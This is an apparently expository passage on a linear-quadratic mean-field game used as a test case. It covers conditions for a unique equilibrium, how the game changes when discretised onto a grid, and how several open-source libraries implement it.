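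The error of a tenth has little effect in this example because the free pull is so strong. The rate at which gaps close differs by less than 2 per cent between ten players and the limit, and the cost differs even less. If ten players start from the same point and all apply the mean-field gain to their gap from the observed average, each expects a cost of about 3.8 and could save only about 0.005 by switching alone to a best response. This saving scales with the square of the error in the gain, so it is about a hundred times smaller with a hundred players.

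Huang, Malhamé and Caines proved a much weaker guarantee for large-population games, of order 1/√N, but it covers players who see only their own state. The ten players in this calculation know the current average, and they need to because it moves randomly. By time 3 its standard deviation is 1.6, not much less than the spread of the players around it. In the limit without common noise, the average never moves, so a player can rely on its starting value. With finitely many players, the error from doing this shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, and with a thousand players it would still be about 0.16 by time 3.

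The exact solutions also make the finite game itself a test case. *Deep Fictitious Play for Finding Markovian Nash Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) trained neural networks on a ten-player version and tracked the relative squared errors in the value function and its gradient during training. *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* used the open-loop equilibrium and added a convergence proof. If all players repeatedly best-respond to each other's previous plans, the plans converge to the open-loop equilibrium as long as a certain constant is below 1. The constant is below 1 when the horizon is short, when K is large, or when c, q and κ − q² are all small. For ten players with the parameters of the worked example, it is about 2, so the proof does not apply. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the same paper reports fast convergence in experiments that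 deliberately violated it.

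## When an equilibrium exists and is unique

The derivation of the closed-form equilibrium also showed that it is unique. A test case needs uniqueness because an algorithm that reached a second equilibrium would be correct and still disagree with the formula. Linear dynamics and quadratic costs do not guarantee a unique equilibrium, since some linear-quadratic games have no equilibrium and others have infinitely many.

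### The general linear-quadratic game

Bensoussan, Sung and colleagues (2014), in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, studied a much larger family of games. In one dimension the state follows

dX = (AX + Ba + Ām) dt + σ dW,

and the player minimises the expected value of

½ ∫ [ QX² + Ra² + Q̄(X − Sm)² ] dt + ½Q_T X_T² + ½Q̄_T (X_T − S_T m_T)².

A is the drift due to the player's own position, and Ā is the drift due to the average. Q penalises distance from zero, regardless of the average. Q̄ penalises distance from S times the average, so it pulls players toward the average when S = 1 and toward twice the average when S = 2. R is positive, and Q and Q̄ are nonnegative. In higher dimensions, these coefficients are matrices.

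Bensoussan and colleagues use the maximum principle to find an equilibrium. It gives each player a second variable, the adjoint p, which is the rate at which the player's remaining cost rises with its state. The best action is a = −(B/R)p, which pushes the state in the direction that lowers this cost. The state evolves forwards from a known starting point, while the adjoint is solved backwards from the end of the game, where the terminal cost determines its value.

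Both variables obey linear equations, so one can average the equations over all players and get equations for the averages alone. The shocks drop out, as does the spread of the population. With m for the average state and p̄ for the average adjoint, an equilibrium requires

m′ = (A + Ā)m − (B²/R)p̄, with m(0) known

p̄′ = −Ap̄ − [Q + Q̄(1 − S)]m, with p̄(T) = [Q_T + Q̄_T(1 − S_T)]m(T).

Bensoussan and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium exactly when this pair of equations has a solution, and that the equilibrium is unique exactly when the solution is. We can therefore study existence and uniqueness using two functions of time instead of distributions and policies.

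The remaining difficulty is that one condition applies at the start and the other at the end, so the equations may have no solution or infinitely many. If both conditions applied at the start, linear equations like these would always have exactly one solution.

### The sign condition in one dimension

In one dimension Bensoussan and colleagues look for a solution in which the average adjoint is a multiple of the average state, p̄ = Γm. The factor Γ then solves a Riccati equation, similar to the one for η. It has a solution for every horizon if

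Q + Q̄(1 − S) ≥ 0,

and likewise for the terminal constants. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. (The paper's abstract says that this always holds in one dimension, but the proof needs the sign condition.)

The expression on the left, multiplied by m, is the slope of the running cost for a player who stands exactly at the average. If it is negative, players in the middle of the crowd would rather be further out than everyone else. Take A = Ā = Q = 0, B = R = Q̄ = 1 and S = 2, with no terminal cost, so that everyone wants to be at twice the average. The left-hand side is −1, and the two equations combine into m″ = −m. The solution is

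m(t) = m(0) cos(T − t) / cos T.

If the population starts at an average of 1, it ends at 1.85 when T = 1 and at 14.1 when T = 1.5. At T = π/2, about 1.57, cos T is zero and there is no equilibrium, because whatever average the players expect, their best responses produce a different one. If the population starts at an average of 0, this horizon has infinitely many equilibria, because the average can follow any multiple of sin t. For slightly longer horizons there is again exactly one equilibrium, but it is strange because the average changes sign. When T = 2, for example, a population that starts at an average of 1 ends at −2.4.

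### Where the test game stands

With the cross term removed, the test game belongs to this family, with A = −(K + q), Ā = K + q, B = R = 1, Q = Q_T = 0, Q̄ = κ − q², Q̄_T = c and S = S_T = 1. Players have no preferred place of their own and want to be exactly where the average is. Therefore Q + Q̄(1 − S) is zero. The sign condition holds, but only just, and the equations become

m′ = −p̄

p̄′ = (K + q)p̄, with p̄(T) = 0.

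The second equation no longer contains m. It is linear and p̄ ends at zero, so p̄ is zero at all times and the average stays at its starting value for every horizon. This matches the earlier derivation, where β = −p̄ was also zero.

The equilibrium is unique only if the starting distribution is given. If the game went on forever and we looked only for stationary equilibria, in which the distribution never changes, a population gathered around 0 would be in equilibrium, and so would the same population gathered around 5 or any other point. In the finite game, the starting average determines which of these positions applies.

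The theory of Bensoussan and colleagues requires Q̄ ≥ 0, which is the convexity condition q² ≤ κ. However, the test game has a unique equilibrium even without it. Let y = m − X as before. For a constant average and no shocks, y′ = −Ky − a, and so

−qay = qyy′ + qKy².

Integrating the first term on the right over the game gives (q/2)(y(T)² − y(0)²). The cross term therefore has the same effect as raising the running penalty from κ to κ + 2Kq and the terminal penalty from c to c + q. Both new penalties are nonnegative, so the total cost is convex in the player's plan even when the running cost is not. Shocks add only a constant, and a moving average adds only a term linear in y.

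When q² > κ, a player far from the average can have a negative running cost while it returns, but it cannot lower its total cost by moving away first. With K = 0, the cross term adds exactly as much cost on the way out as it subtracts on the way back. For q = 1, κ = 0.5 and K = 0, the long-run feedback gain is 0.71, an ordinary value.

### The earlier condition of Huang, Caines and Malhamé

Huang, Caines and Malhamé had already studied a one-dimensional game of this kind in *An Invariance Principle in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2007). Their game penalizes each player's position by (x − γm)², where γ plays the role of S, and adds a quadratic penalty on effort. The proof starts from a guessed path of the average, computes everyone's best response to it and obtains a new path. If this step always multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1,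 it is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one path that reproduces itself. Their condition requires an upper bound on this factor to be below 1. Bensoussan and colleagues restate the condition, after correcting two misprints, and compare it with their own.

The comparison is simplest when only actions and shocks move the players, so that A = Ā = 0, and when B = R = 1. The integrals in the condition can then be worked out exactly, and it becomes

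|γ| (1 − 1/cosh T) < 1.

Bensoussan and colleagues write e^(−T) instead of 1/cosh T, apparently by mistake. This does not affect their conclusion that the condition covers every horizon only if |γ| ≤ 1. Their own sign condition, which is γ ≤ 1 in this case, does not limit the horizon.

| Players want to be at | Huang, Caines and Malhamé's condition holds for | Sign condition holds for | A unique equilibrium exists for |
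|---|---|---|---|
| −2 times the average | T below 1.32 | every T | every T |
| the average | every T | every T | every T |
| 2 times the average | T below 1.32 | no T | every T except π/2, 3π/2, … |

Neither condition implies the other. The earlier one depends on the size of the crowd's influence but not on its direction, so it is equally strict whether players avoid the crowd or try to outdo it. But it covers short games in which the sign condition fails.

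In the test game, the average enters twice, through the players' preferences and through the pull K. With the parameters of the worked example but no terminal penalty, the bound on the factor is about 1.1, so the earlier condition fails even though the equilibrium is unique. The bound adds the sizes of effects that partly cancel, since players need less effort to follow the crowd when the dynamics already carry them along with it.

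### More than one dimension

When the state is a vector, the equation for Γ becomes a nonsymmetric Riccati equation. Equations of this type do not come from any ordinary control problem, and the usual existence results do not apply to them. Bensoussan and colleagues instead use a contraction argument of their own. If Q is invertible, there is exactly one equilibrium whenever

√T ‖φ‖ ‖Ā‖ (1 + ‖D‖) + ‖D‖ < 1, where D = Q̄(I − S).

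Here I is the identity matrix. The other symbols are sizes measured relative to Q:

- ‖D‖ is the largest size of Q^(−1/2) D Q^(−1/2) during the game. It compares the crowd's influence on preferences with the player's own reasons to stay near zero.
- ‖Ā‖ is the largest size of ĀQ^(−1/2), the crowd's influence on movement.
- ‖φ‖ measures how much a displacement would weigh in the player's own state costs over the rest of the game if nobody corrected it.

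The condition does not depend on B or R, which determine how strongly the players' actions affect their states and how heavily those actions are penalized. It always holds if the crowd has no influence. If the crowd influences preferences but not movement, the first term vanishes and the horizon does not matter. If the crowd influences movement, the horizon has to be short enough. The condition of Huang, Caines and Malhamé could also be extended to vectors, but checking it would require solving a matrix Riccati equation.

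This theorem does not cover the test game, because Q is zero there. Bensoussan and colleagues offer a variant that replaces Q with any other positive matrix and puts the difference into D. But Q + D is zero in the test game, so the new D is always the negative of the chosen matrix, and ‖D‖ equals 1. The condition then fails for every horizon, however short. This kind of contraction argument needs players to have their own reason to stay where they are, which players in the test game lack.

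Bensoussan and colleagues also show that existence can really fail in two dimensions. Their example has S = I, B = I, Ā = −A and no terminal cost, with

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1, −1.9 | −1.2, 1.7 |
| R⁻¹ | 2, 3.1 | 3.1, 4.9 |
| Q | 3.6, −0.6 | −0.6, 0.2 |

Q and R are positive definite, so the players dislike being far from zero and dislike effort. Since S = I, they also want to be near the average. In one dimension, these properties would guarantee a unique equilibrium.

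Finding an equilibrium means choosing the two components of p̄(0) so that both components of p̄(T) are zero. This gives two linear equations in two unknowns, which have a unique solution unless their determinant is zero. The determinant is 1 for T = 0. Bensoussan and colleagues computed it as 0.124 for T = 0.83 and −0.130 for T = 0.86, so it must be zero at some horizon in between. At that horizon, some starting averages allow no equilibrium, and the others, which lie on a single line, each allow infinitely many.

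The failure resembles the one at T = π/2 in the game where everyone wants to be at twice the average. In that game, the solutions for m and p̄ involved sines and cosines because the sign condition failed. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix of the equations has a pair of complex eigenvalues, about −1.9 ± 1.5i, so the solutions can oscillate even though every cost has the right sign. A second example, in which Ā is not −A, fails at some horizon below 1.

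A cross term between state and action makes the general theory harder. *Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (Bensoussan, Li and Yam, 2023) allows such terms in any number of dimensions. It gives two sufficient conditions for a unique equilibrium, both of which require the cross term and the influence of the average to be small, and another example without an equilibrium. The test game avoids these difficulties because it has one dimension and a change of variables removes its cross term.

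### Lasry-Lions monotonicity

Outside the linear-quadratic family, researchers usually prove uniqueness with a condition that Lasry and Lions introduced. Let r(x, μ) be the part of the reward that depends on a player's position x and the population's distribution μ. The reward is Lasry-Lions monotone if, for any two distributions μ₁ and μ₂,

∫ [ r(x, μ₁) − r(x, μ₂) ] d(μ₁ − μ₂)(x) ≤ 0.

The inequality is reversed for costs, as in *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022). The integral adds the average reward of players distributed as μ₁ in a crowd μ₁ to that of players distributed as μ₂ in a crowd μ₂, then subtracts the two averages with the crowds exchanged. Under the condition, players do no better in total when the crowd is distributed as they are than when the crowds are exchanged, which roughly means that they dislike crowding. In the example with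 places A and B, where players lose an amount equal to the share of the population in their place, the integral for the splits 80–20 and 60–40 is −(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.08.

The uniqueness proof is short. Suppose a game has two equilibria, with policies π₁ and π₂ and populations μ₁ and μ₂. Each policy is a best response to its own population, so

J(π₁; μ₁) ≥ J(π₂; μ₁) and J(π₂; μ₂) ≥ J(π₁; μ₂).

We now add the two inequalities and move everything to the left. If the crowd affects neither movements nor the cost of actions, all terms that involve actions cancel, leaving only the integral above, summed over time, which must be at least zero. By monotonicity it is also at most zero, so it equals zero. If monotonicity holds strictly, the two populations are therefore the same.

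The test game has r(x, μ) = −(κ/2)(m − x)², where m is the mean of μ. Let m₁ and m₂ be the means of the two distributions. Then

r(x, μ₁) − r(x, μ₂) = −(κ/2)(m₁² − m₂²) + κx(m₁ − m₂).

The first term does not depend on x, so it disappears when integrated against the difference of two distributions. Integrating x against this difference gives m₁ − m₂. The result is

κ(m₁ − m₂)².

This is positive whenever the means differ and κ > 0, but the condition requires it to be at most zero. The terminal reward likewise gives c(m₁ − m₂)². So the test game violates Lasry-Lions monotonicity for every pair of populations with different averages. If one population stands at 0 and the other at 1, players earn the most reward with their own group, and exchanging the crowds lowers their total reward by κ. Ahuja (2014), in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, makes the same observation about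 the cost (x − m)².

Two other features of the game fall outside the definition. The pull K(m − x) makes movements depend on the crowd, and the cross term makes the cost of an action depend on the crowd. The cancellation in the proof works only if both are absent. Removing the cross term by a change of variables doesn't help, because it moves q into the dynamics.

There is a version of the condition for costs that depend on state and action together. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) describes an earlier uniqueness proof that used it. It compares joint distributions of states and actions, and for costs it requires an integral of at least zero. In the test game this integral is

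−κ(m₁ − m₂)² − q(m₁ − m₂)(a₁ − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average actions. If the average actions are equal and the average states are not, the integral is negative for κ > 0, so the game fails this version too.

A game that violates Lasry-Lions monotonicity can still have a unique equilibrium, but this proof of uniqueness does not apply to it. The test game and the two-place game with the sign of the crowding term reversed both violate the condition, yet the test game has only one equilibrium and the two-place game has several. The condition isn't always sufficient for uniqueness either. Graber and Mészáros construct a game without noise that satisfies it strongly and still has many equilibria. All players start at the same point, and two destinations, one on each side, are equally good. Any split of the population between them is an equilibrium, because the cost depends only on a quantity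 that has the same value at both. In that game, Lasry-Lions monotonicity determines each player's cost but not where the players go.

Graber and Mészáros quote a remark from around 2019 that no other general criterion for uniqueness over arbitrary horizons was known. Convergence proofs for learning algorithms often rely on the condition too, and those that do don't cover the test game. One example is the proof for fictitious play that Perrin and colleagues cite in support of their method.

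### Displacement monotonicity

A different condition does fit players who are attracted to each other. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, call it displacement monotonicity, and trace it in mean-field games to Ahuja, who had used an essentially equivalent condition under the name weak monotonicity. It compares slopes of the cost, not costs. Let each player have a position X₁ in one population and a position X₂ in another, with means m₁ and m₂. A cost g(x, μ) is displacement monotone if, for every such pairing,

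E[ (g_x(X₁, μ₁) − g_x(X₂, μ₂)) (X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0,

where g_x is the derivative with respect to the player's own position. In words, if all players are displaced from X₂ to X₁, the change in the slopes must on average push them back, or at least not push them further.

For the running penalty g = (κ/2)(m − x)², the slope is κ(x − m). Writing Z for the displacement X₁ − X₂, the expression becomes

κ E[ (Z − E[Z]) Z ] = κ Var(Z).

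A variance is never negative, so the running and terminal penalties are both displacement monotone. Ahuja gives (x − m)² as an example of a cost that satisfies this condition but not Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

In general, neither Lasry-Lions monotonicity nor displacement monotonicity implies the other. Gangbo and colleagues show that a displacement monotone cost must be convex in the player's own position, which Lasry-Lions monotonicity does not require. Ahuja proves that Lasry-Lions monotonicity is the stronger condition when costs are convex in this sense. The convexity requirement rules out a game with two separate meeting places, where costs are low at both and higher in between. The test game has no such competing meeting places. Graber and Mészáros add two conditions, independent of each other and of the first two, and expect that there are more.

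Ahuja's proof of uniqueness covers a game in which each player's state is driven by their own action and by individual and common noise, and the only costs are for effort and final position. The test game with K = q = κ = 0 is a special case. Suppose there are two equilibria, and consider the same player with the same initial state and shocks in both. Let ΔX be the difference between the player's two states and ΔY the difference between the two adjoints. The action is minus the adjoint, so ΔX changes at the rate −ΔY, while ΔY has no drift. The expected product E[ΔX ΔY] therefore starts at zero and falls at the rate E[ΔY²]. At the end of the game, ΔY is the difference between the slopes of the terminal cost in the two equilibria, so displacement monotonicity implies that the expected product is not negative. This is possible only if ΔY is zero throughout, so the two equilibria have the same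 actions.

The condition does not have to hold strictly, and in the test game it does not. Var(Z) is zero when every player moves by the same distance, because the penalties depend only on gaps. Only the cost of effort keeps the population from drifting together, and this cost is tiny for small drifts. In the worked example, if everyone follows the equilibrium policy but adds a constant 0.1 to the action, the average ends 0.3 away from its correct value. The exploitability of this policy is only about 0.01, little more than 1 per cent of the score for never acting. Comparing the learned average directly with the exact one is therefore useful.

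### The pull of the dynamics

Displacement monotonicity of the costs settles the matter only if the average does not enter the dynamics. For other games, Gangbo and colleagues state a condition on the Hamiltonian, a function that combines the dynamics and the running cost. With p for the derivative of the value function in x, the Hamiltonian of the test game is

H = ½p² − (K + q)(m − x)p − ½(κ − q²)(m − x)².

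The condition says that a certain quadratic expression in the displacements Z must never be positive. Its extra term accounts for the way the crowd changes the effect of p. Working it out for the test game gives

−(κ − q²) Var(Z) + ¼(K + q)² E[Z]².

If all players move by the same distance, the variance is zero and the second term is positive, unless K and q are both zero. The full game fails the test even though the costs pass it.

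As with the cross term, a change of variables helps. Bansil and Mészáros (2024), in *Hidden monotonicity and canonical transformations for mean field games and master equations*, use such changes to find monotonicity in games that seem to lack it. In the test game it is enough to add ¼(K + q)x² to the value function and rewrite the Hamiltonian accordingly. The expression then becomes

−[ κ − q² + ¾(K + q)² ] Var(Z),

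which is never positive when q² ≤ κ. The terminal cost gains the same quadratic term and remains displacement monotone. In its new form the full game therefore passes the test, with common shifts again as the borderline case.

The theorem of Gangbo and colleagues still does not cover the game, because it also assumes that the terminal cost has a bounded slope, and the slope of a quadratic cost is unbounded. The simplest proof of uniqueness for the test game still uses the pair of equations for m and p̄, and it requires no monotonicity condition.

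## From the real line to a grid, and what can be checked there

Tabular algorithms store a separate number for every combination of step, state and action, so they cannot run on a game whose states and actions are real numbers. To test them, Perrin and colleagues cut the linear-quadratic game into time steps and cells. The resulting game resembles the continuous one but has a slightly different solution, so anyone comparing a learned policy with a formula must decide which formula applies.

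### The grid game

In the version by Perrin and colleagues, states are whole numbers from −L to L and actions are whole numbers from −M to M. A player in state xₙ who takes action aₙ moves to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + [K(mₙ − xₙ) + aₙ]Δ + σ√Δ εₙ,

rounded to the closest state. Here Δ is the length of a time step and εₙ is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward at each step is the running reward of the continuous game multiplied by Δ, and the last step brings the terminal reward −(c/2)(m − x)².

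The experiments used 100 states, 30 steps of length Δ = 0.1 and M = 37, with the constants of the earlier worked example (K = 1, q = 0.01, κ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 3). The figure of 100 must be approximate, because a range from −L to L always contains an odd number of states. A Q-table for this game has about 225,000 entries, few enough for a computer to calculate exactly.

An action is a speed, because the rule multiplies it by Δ to get the distance moved. An action of 37 moves the player 3.7 cells and an action of 1 moves it 0.1 cells, although the paper says that a player can move up to M cells per step. The shocks have a standard deviation of σ√Δ = 0.95 cells per step, which is much larger than the movement from the smallest actions.

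The width of a cell is always 1, so a finer grid means more cells and a larger σ. Multiplying all positions, actions and σ by the same factor leaves the feedback gains unchanged and multiplies the costs by the square of that factor. Doubling both σ and the number of states is therefore equivalent to halving the cell width. Perrin and colleagues note that they adapt σ to the number of states.

A second experiment included common noise with ρ = 0.5, so the last term of the rule becomes σ√Δ(ρξₙ + √(1 − ρ²) εₙ), where ξₙ is the common shock.

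### The game in software libraries

Several open-source libraries include the grid game. DeepMind's OpenSpiel, a large collection of games and learning algorithms, lists it as mean_field_lin_quad. A user who loads it by name alone gets the default size and horizon, so published results should include both values. One of the library's tests creates the game with 100 states and 30 steps, as in the original experiments.

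That test plays random actions and, after every step, sets the population to be spread evenly over the grid. It checks that the game runs for the right number of steps and copies its state correctly, but it never computes an equilibrium. OpenSpiel's tests for another mean-field game, in which drivers choose routes, use the known equilibrium of a small road network and check that its exploitability is exactly 0. They also check that the exploitability of the social optimum is 0.75. A similar test for the linear-quadratic game would need a known equilibrium of the grid version, and the continuous formula does not supply one.

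MFGLib is a library for mean-field games alone. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MFGLib*, describe OpenSpiel as the closest alternative but find it hard to customise. They add that its documentation calls the mean-field code experimental. The page MFGLib's *Environments* credits the linear-quadratic game to Perrin and colleagues and uses their constants, but its default game is far smaller:

| | Perrin and colleagues | MFGLib defaults |
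|---|---|---|
| Steps | 30 | 3 |
| States | about 100 | 11 (el = 5) |
| Actions | −37 to 37 | −2 to 2 (m = 2) |
| Step length Δ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| K, q, κ, c, σ | 1, 0.01, 0.5, 1, 3 | the same |
| Starting distribution | two separate bell shapes | uniform |
| Common noise | ρ = 0.5 in one experiment | no such parameter |

The numbers of states and actions in the last column assume that el and m stand for L and M. The default horizon is T = 3. In the continuous game, T is a length of time, but MFGLib's *Quickstart* defines it as the number of the last step, so the default game lasts only 0.3 units of time rather than 3. To recreate the original, a user has to set T = 30, el = 50 and m = 37 and supply the starting distribution.

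*Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient* (2026) introduces a third library, MFAX, which separates problems in which an algorithm is given the transition rule from those in which it has only samples. On the linear-quadratic game, which the paper calls a standard environment, MFAX updates the population ten times as fast as OpenSpiel and a thousand times as fast as MFGLib.

### Three reference answers

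A learned policy can be compared with three different solutions:

- **The continuous formula** solves the game with continuous time, states and actions. Perrin and colleagues use it as their benchmark.
- **The discrete-time solution** keeps the steps of length Δ but lets states and actions be any real numbers. It is also exact, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it.
- **The grid equilibrium** solves the game that the algorithm actually plays, with whole-number actions, rounding and edges. It has no formula, but a computer can find it.

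The time steps alone cause the gap between the continuous formula and the discrete-time solution. The gap between that solution and the grid equilibrium comes from the cells, the edges and the limited set of actions.

### Solving the game in discrete time

Let y = m − x be the player's gap, and suppose for now that the average stays where it is. After one step the gap is

y′ = (1 − KΔ)y − aΔ − σ√Δ ε.

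(In this section a prime marks the next step, not a derivative.) As in continuous time, the remaining cost is a quadratic function of the gap. Write it as ½Py² plus a constant at the next step. The player then chooses a to minimise

[½a² − qay + (κ/2)y²]Δ + ½P E[y′²].

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = qy + P E[y′].

The continuous policy has a similar form, a = qy + ηy, but there the player reacts to the current gap. In discrete time the relevant gap is the one the player expects at the end of the step, because the action stays the same until then. That gap depends on the action itself. Replacing E[y′] with (1 − KΔ)y − aΔ and solving for a gives

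a = [q + P(1 − KΔ)] / (1 + PΔ) · (m − x).

Putting this action back into the cost and collecting the terms in y² gives the recursion for P:

Pₙ = { (κ − q²)Δ + Pₙ₊₁[ (1 − (K + q)Δ)² + (κ − q²)Δ² ] } / (1 + Pₙ₊₁Δ), with P_N = c.

This is the discrete-time Riccati equation. One solves it backwards from the last step, and it becomes the continuous Riccati equation as Δ goes to zero. The parameters K, q and κ again enter only through K + q and κ − q².

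We still have to check that the average stays constant. If it moved, the remaining cost would also contain a term βy, and the optimal action would be a = qy + P E[y′] + β′. In equilibrium, both gaps average to zero over all players, so the average action equals β′. Working out how the cost changes with the gap then gives β = [1 − (K + q)Δ]β′. Since β is zero at the end of the game, it is zero at every step, and so is the average action.

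As in continuous time, common noise changes neither the recursion nor the gains.

### How much the time steps matter

Far from the end of the game, P settles at a constant value. With the parameters of the experiments, this value solves

P² + 1.868P − 0.4999 = 0,

which gives P = 0.237. The long-run feedback gain is therefore

(0.01 + 0.237 × 0.9) / 1.0237 = 0.219,

compared with 0.233 in the continuous formula.

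If g is the gain, the variance v of the population follows

v′ = [1 − (K + g)Δ]² v + σ²Δ.

In the long run the shrinkage in the first term balances the new noise in the second. With g = 0.219 the bracket is 0.878 and its square is 0.771, so the variance is 0.9/0.229 = 3.93. The continuous formula gives 3.65. Very little of this difference comes from the lower gain, since players who used the continuous gain in discrete time would still have a variance of 3.89. Most of it arises because the pull and the players' actions respond only to the positions at the start of a step, so nothing counteracts a shock that arrives during a step until the next step begins.

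The table shows both solutions over the whole game for a population that starts at its average.

| Step | Time | Gain, continuous | Gain, discrete | Variance, continuous | Variance, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.219 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.222 | 3.33 | 3.64 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.267 | 3.55 | 3.85 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.418 | 0.406 | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| 29 | 2.9 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 2.96 | 3.28 |
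| 30 | 3 | – | – | 2.77 | 3.09 |

The discrete gain is lower for most of the game but higher at the last decision, when P equals the full terminal penalty, c = 1, while η has reached only 0.79. The final variance is 12 per cent higher than in the continuous game, and the expected cost is 4.53 instead of 4.24.

These differences hardly affect a player's payoff. If everyone in the discrete-time game uses the continuous-time gains, a single player can improve its payoff by only about 0.001 by switching to a best response, whereas the exploitability of never acting is 0.77. Using the wrong formula would therefore not show up in exploitability, but it would show up in a careful measurement of the variance.

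The error in the gain is roughly proportional to Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the long-run gain is 0.2315, about a tenth as far from the continuous value. On a grid, however, shorter steps cause a new problem because the movement in each step becomes small compared with a cell.

### Rounding

Without noise, rounding removes small movements. A player four cells from the average who does nothing has a drift of 0.4 cells per step, which rounds to zero, so the player never moves. On the real line, the same player would cover most of the distance to the average in two units of time.

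Rounding can also lower the effort cost of moving. Suppose a player is three cells from the average. An action of 1 gives a drift of 0.4 cells, which rounds to zero, but an action of 3 gives a drift of 0.6 cells, which rounds to a full cell, at a cost of 0.45. To move a full cell in one step on the real line, the player would need an action of 7, at a cost of 2.45. On a noiseless grid, the best policy is therefore to do nothing or to choose an action just large enough to cross a rounding threshold, rather than an action proportional to the player's distance from the average.

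Noise can correct this, because a drift of 0.3 cells makes a shock more likely to carry the player into the next cell on one side and less likely on the other. If the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.95 cells, the average movement after rounding is 0.3 cells, with an error of less than a millionth of a cell. Rounding does add variance of about 1/12 per step. This is 9 per cent of the variance of the shocks, and it raises the long-run variance of the population from 3.93 to about 4.30.

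This works only if the shocks are fairly large relative to the cells. With Δ = 0.01 and the same cells, the shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.3 cells, and rounding removes about a third of any small drift. Shorter time steps therefore also need smaller cells.

The shocks must also take many values. Perrin and colleagues describe εₙ as a standard normal variable "discretized over" the range from −3σ to 3σ, which is −9 to 9 for σ = 3. They do not give the spacing or the probabilities. Cutting off the tails at 9 standard deviations has no noticeable effect, but the spacing matters a lot.

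Suppose that ε takes only whole-number values, with probabilities proportional to the normal density. Its variance is still almost exactly 1. Each shock now moves the player by a multiple of 0.95 cells, which is so close to a whole number of cells that rounding treats a small drift in much the same way whatever the shock is:

| Drift (cells) | Average movement, finely spaced shocks | Average movement, whole-number ε |
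|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

In the discrete-time solution, a player two cells from the average has a drift of 0.24 cells towards it. About four fifths of the population is within two cells of the average. With whole-number shocks, none of these players would move towards the average unless they acted more strongly than the formula prescribes.

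This changes the best response. For a player two cells from the average at the last decision, both formulas give an action of about 1.6, which rounds to 2. With whole-number shocks, an action of 2 has an expected cost of 2.49, counting effort, cross term and terminal penalty, barely less than the 2.50 for doing nothing. An action of 4 lowers the expected cost to 1.76, because the drift of 0.6 cells almost always rounds up. With finely spaced shocks, the formulas are right, and the expected cost is 1.97 for an action of 2 and 2.26 for an action of 4.

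OpenSpiel contains a related game that avoids rounding. Its players dislike crowds and move around a circle, and the game approximates a continuous model with an explicit solution. Actions and shocks are whole numbers of cells, so no player lands between two cells. The cost depends on the distance moved divided by the length of the time step. But the smallest movement is a full cell, which in the linear-quadratic game with Δ = 0.1 would mean a speed of 10 and an effort cost of 5 for a single step. That is more than the expected cost of the entire game, so this design would need much smaller cells.

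### Whole-number actions, limits and edges

With finely spaced shocks, the restriction to whole-number actions is the main remaining difference from the discrete-time solution. A long-run gain of 0.219 gives an action of 0.22 at a gap of 1 and 0.44 at a gap of 2. Both round to 0, so players in the middle of the population do nothing. At gaps from 3 to 6, the action rounds to 1. This rounding raises the expected cost over the game by roughly 0.1, which is small but about a hundred times the loss from using the continuous gains in discrete time.

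The policy near the average therefore does not determine the gain. For a player one cell from the average, an action of 0 is compatible with any gain below 0.5. A player 20 cells away should choose 4 at the start of the game, which limits the gain to between 0.175 and 0.225. The two separate clusters in the experiments by Perrin and colleagues are useful because many players start far from the average.

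The limit of 37 on actions has almost no effect. A player at the edge of the grid, 50 cells from an average at the center, should start with an action of about 11. The limit would matter only for a player still 45 cells from the average at the last decision, and the pull toward the average alone makes this practically impossible.

The edges do not matter much in the large game either. A player who would land beyond the edge is placed on it, so outward shocks there are partly lost. But at a distance of 50 cells, the pull moves a player inwards by 5 cells per step, more than five times the standard deviation of the shocks. By the end of the game, almost everyone is within 6 cells of the average.

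In MFGLib's default game, by contrast, the action limits and edges affect the whole solution. Two of the 11 states are edges, so 18 per cent of players begin at an edge under a uniform start. The unrestricted gains for the three decisions are 0.55, 0.66 and 0.83. A player five cells from the average should therefore begin with an action of 2.7, but the largest available is 2. At the last decision, the limit restricts every player more than 2.4 cells from the average. Even without the limit, three steps would close only about two fifths of a player's starting gap. The default game is a quick way to check that code runs, but neither formula is a suitable reference for it.

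Edges also break a symmetry of the continuous game, where shifting the whole population changes nothing. If only one cluster starts close to an edge, the edge pushes some of its players inwards and the average drifts. Common noise can have the same effect on a small grid, since it moves the average with a standard deviation of 2.6 cells over 30 steps.

### The equilibrium of the grid game

Finding the equilibrium of a mean-field game normally requires many rounds of best responses. In this game one round is enough if the starting distribution is symmetric about the centre of the grid. The population affects players only through its average, so one can guess that the average stays at the centre and compute a best response by backward induction. Players at equal distances on either side of the centre face mirror-image problems. If the code breaks ties symmetrically, their actions are mirror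 images too, so the average stays at the centre, as guessed.

A drift of exactly half a cell is common when K = 1 and Δ = 0.1, and many programming languages round halves to the nearest even number, so a player in an odd state moves while one in an even state stays. If the centre of the grid lies between two cells, as it does with 100 states, one of two mirror-image players then moves and the other stays.

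For other starting distributions, it is unclear whether an exact equilibrium exists. The usual existence proofs assume that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the population, but with rounding and a finite set of shocks, they jump. For example, a player who does nothing and receives no shock stays in place if the average is 4.99 cells away but moves a full cell if it is 5.01 cells away. The uniqueness proof for the continuous game does not apply either, because it relies on linear equations.

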